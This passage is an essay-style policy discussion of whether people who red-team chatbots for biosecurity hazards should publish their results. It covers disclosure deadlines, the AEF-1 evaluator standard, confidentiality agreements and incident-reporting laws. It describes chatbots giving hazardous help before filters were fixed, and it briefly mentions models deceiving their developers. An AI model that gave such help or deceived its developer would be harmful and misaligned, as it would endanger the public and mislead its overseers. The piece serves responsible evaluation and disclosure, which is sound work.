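Outsiders also need enough public information to check safety claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by companies or by evaluators the companies choose. That fairly describes most testing before release, but "entirely" goes too far because SecureBio runs BioTIER on public products.

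A public warning may also reach policymakers when a private one would not. The New York Times reports that several leading biosecurity experts left the US executive branch in 2025, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, and that the administration had not replaced them. Budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half. A White House official replied that some staff at the council and several agencies still worked on biosecurity. A confidential briefing is of little use unless someone who receives it has the expertise to judge it. Published work can also reach legislators, as the MIT exercise did.

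Those who favour restraint can answer that most of the benefits of publication don't depend on releasing hazardous text. The senators who cited the MIT exercise didn't need the names of the pathogens, and publishing a high failure rate can embarrass a company even without a transcript. Checking whether the biology is right does require the text, but only a few qualified people have to see it.

### The case for restraint

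The most obvious danger, which worries Esvelt himself, is that a reader could put a published question to another chatbot or use the published answer. That answer remains just as useful after every company has blocked the question.

False alarms also do harm. An exaggerated story can lead a company to block useful research or persuade a would-be attacker that chatbots are more helpful than they are.

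Letting each tester decide alone what to publish is also risky. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which one person can impose a result that the rest of a community doesn't want. Suppose ten experts hold the same dangerous transcript and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one will publish it. Consulting one another first can lower that chance.

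People who favour publicity argue that attackers already know about the subject. Dario Amodei has said publicly that biology is the risk that worries him most, so another general warning tells attackers little they don't already know. This argument is a good defence of publishing articles about the problem, but not of publishing a particular method or target.

They can also point out that suppression attracts attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it and lets attackers learn which approaches experts fear. This is a reason to decide early and quietly, but hardly a reason to publish everything.

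The arguments for restraint mostly concern what a chatbot said, so testers can often keep its answer private and still publish the fact that it failed, which is mainly what the arguments for publicity concern.

### Ways to publish less than everything

Journalists usually leave out names and details, as The New York Times did with Relman's test. But the newspaper described the topics of some other conversations in enough detail to create an attention hazard, even without providing a protocol.

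Another approach is to let outside experts read the full text in private, as the newspaper did with seven specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors do something similar for whole companies, examining confidential material and publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Readers then have to trust the auditor, but an auditor who examines many companies has a reputation to lose and can compare them.

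Evaluators who use a fixed set of questions can publish the scores and keep the questions secret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) says it withholds chemical, biological and jailbreak details to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of developers' training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough information for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. The two policies are compatible if a second evaluator can run the secret questions under the same security rules.

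Testers can also report a problem to the developer before telling anyone else. Security researchers who do this often set a deadline for making the problem public. The US cybersecurity agency, for example, may disclose a software flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Millett, who writes about the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, doubts that such deadlines suit biology, because some flaws may take far longer to fix or be impossible to fix. He would still tell the people who need to know, including toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity professionals.

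Unlike DNA screening, chatbots have safeguards that a company can often change quickly. OpenAI gave SecureBio an updated GPT-6.2 Astra a week after hearing that an early version rarely refused one hazardous task, and SecureBio published the refusal rates a month later. A deadline of a few weeks therefore seems reasonable for announcing that a chatbot failed. No deadline makes sense for publishing the hazardous answer, which is just as dangerous after the chatbot is fixed. Setting a deadline is harder for models that people can download, because the developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

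### The AEF-1 standard

When evaluators withhold evidence, readers need some other reason to believe them. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued a standard and checklist called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. METR (2025) contributed to the standard and says it covers evaluators' independence, their access to models and the transparency of their work. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against the standard.

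Evaluators following the standard state, for example, that the company under test did not control them and that they have disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious gaps. One checklist item covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, but not people who have just left, consultants who have finished a contract or anyone considering a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. The rule against control also does not expressly cover the company's rivals, though evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding.

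Bak-Coleman describes a real case in which one evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and "No" was still the correct answer on the checklist. His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told its readers more than that question required. The same question might not cover Esvelt's consulting for Anthropic and OpenAI if it had ended before he tested their chatbots.

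These gaps are easy to close, and some evaluators already have stricter rules. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in the company from an assessment, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Evaluators' dependence on companies for future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is a harder problem because a checklist can't remove the temptation to be gentle.

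### Agreements that stop testers naming a product

Relman's confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot he tested. A company has legitimate reasons for such a clause. An unreleased product is a trade secret, and naming a chatbot that gives dangerous answers would help an attacker choose which one to use.

Both reasons are weaker once the company has released the product and repaired the fault. An attacker then learns little from the chatbot's name, but customers can use it to ask the company what it changed, and other testers can check whether the repair worked. Relman tested a chatbot in the summer of 2025 and still could not name it the following April. The case for keeping the pathogen secret indefinitely is much stronger.

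In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have narrower non-disclosure agreements, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that doesn't end when the findings are unflattering. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. They would let companies redact a report only through a time-limited process to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

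Agreements should put a time limit on redactions that protect trade secrets, but not on those that hide hazardous biology. The tester could then name the product after a set date, while the biological details would stay redacted.

Outside experts have little legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers from using contracts to stop employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks from warning the authorities about them. Because the law protects these employees, it probably doesn't cover a hired consultant like Relman.

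### Should companies have to report dangerous exchanges?

In the cases the Wall Street Journal reported, OpenAI banned the users but didn't tell the authorities. A duty to report would have let the police compare the users' names with what they already knew. It could also reveal someone who moves from one company's chatbot to another's after each ban.

If companies had to report every flagged user, most of the people they reported would be innocent. In the earlier example of a million users, police would receive the names of about 2,000 innocent people, including novelists, students and red-teamers, for each dangerous one. Companies might also look less carefully if every discovery created a legal obligation. A narrower duty would apply only after a trained person had reviewed the account and found a credible sign of intent to cause harm.

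Reporting a model's failures raises fewer privacy problems, because a regulator can learn that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer without learning who asked. Existing laws require little of this reporting. Under the California act, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A dangerous answer to a tester would not normally qualify if it caused no harm.

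New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it too defines an incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

European regulators can learn about a model in other ways. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and give the latest version to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code recommends, but doesn't require, publishing the documentation. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission examine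 a model's internal files and use any level of access the company gives its own employees. With that access, officials could repeat a dangerous test themselves and publish only the result.

### What a safe summary can contain

Suppose a microbiologist tests a chatbot and finds a serious fault. She could publish the following without helping an attacker much:

- She tested a named version of the chatbot, as an ordinary user, between 3 and 7 June.
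- She made 30 separate attempts at one hazardous task, and the chatbot gave substantial help in 12.
- Two virologists with no tie to the company read the answers, mixed with harmless ones, and judged 9 of the 12 accurate.
- The company received the transcripts on 8 June and changed its filter on 20 June.
- She repeated all 30 attempts on 25 June, and the chatbot refused every time.

Readers of the summary would learn that the fault was common, that the biology was mostly right and that the repair made a large difference. They could also work out that the chatbot might still fail almost 10% of the time, because 30 refusals are too few to rule that out. The summary omits the pathogen, the questions and the tester's cover story, but she gives these details to the company and an independent reviewer. If the company had not repaired the fault, she might delay naming the version while she warned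 a government institute.

She should also explain what kind of material she removed and whether it matters to her conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concerns AI agents inside companies, states that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. California similarly requires developers that redact their mandatory public safety documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

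Finally, the microbiologist can publish a cryptographic hash of her transcripts, a short string calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the company later disputes her account, a reviewer with permission to read the originals can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited them.
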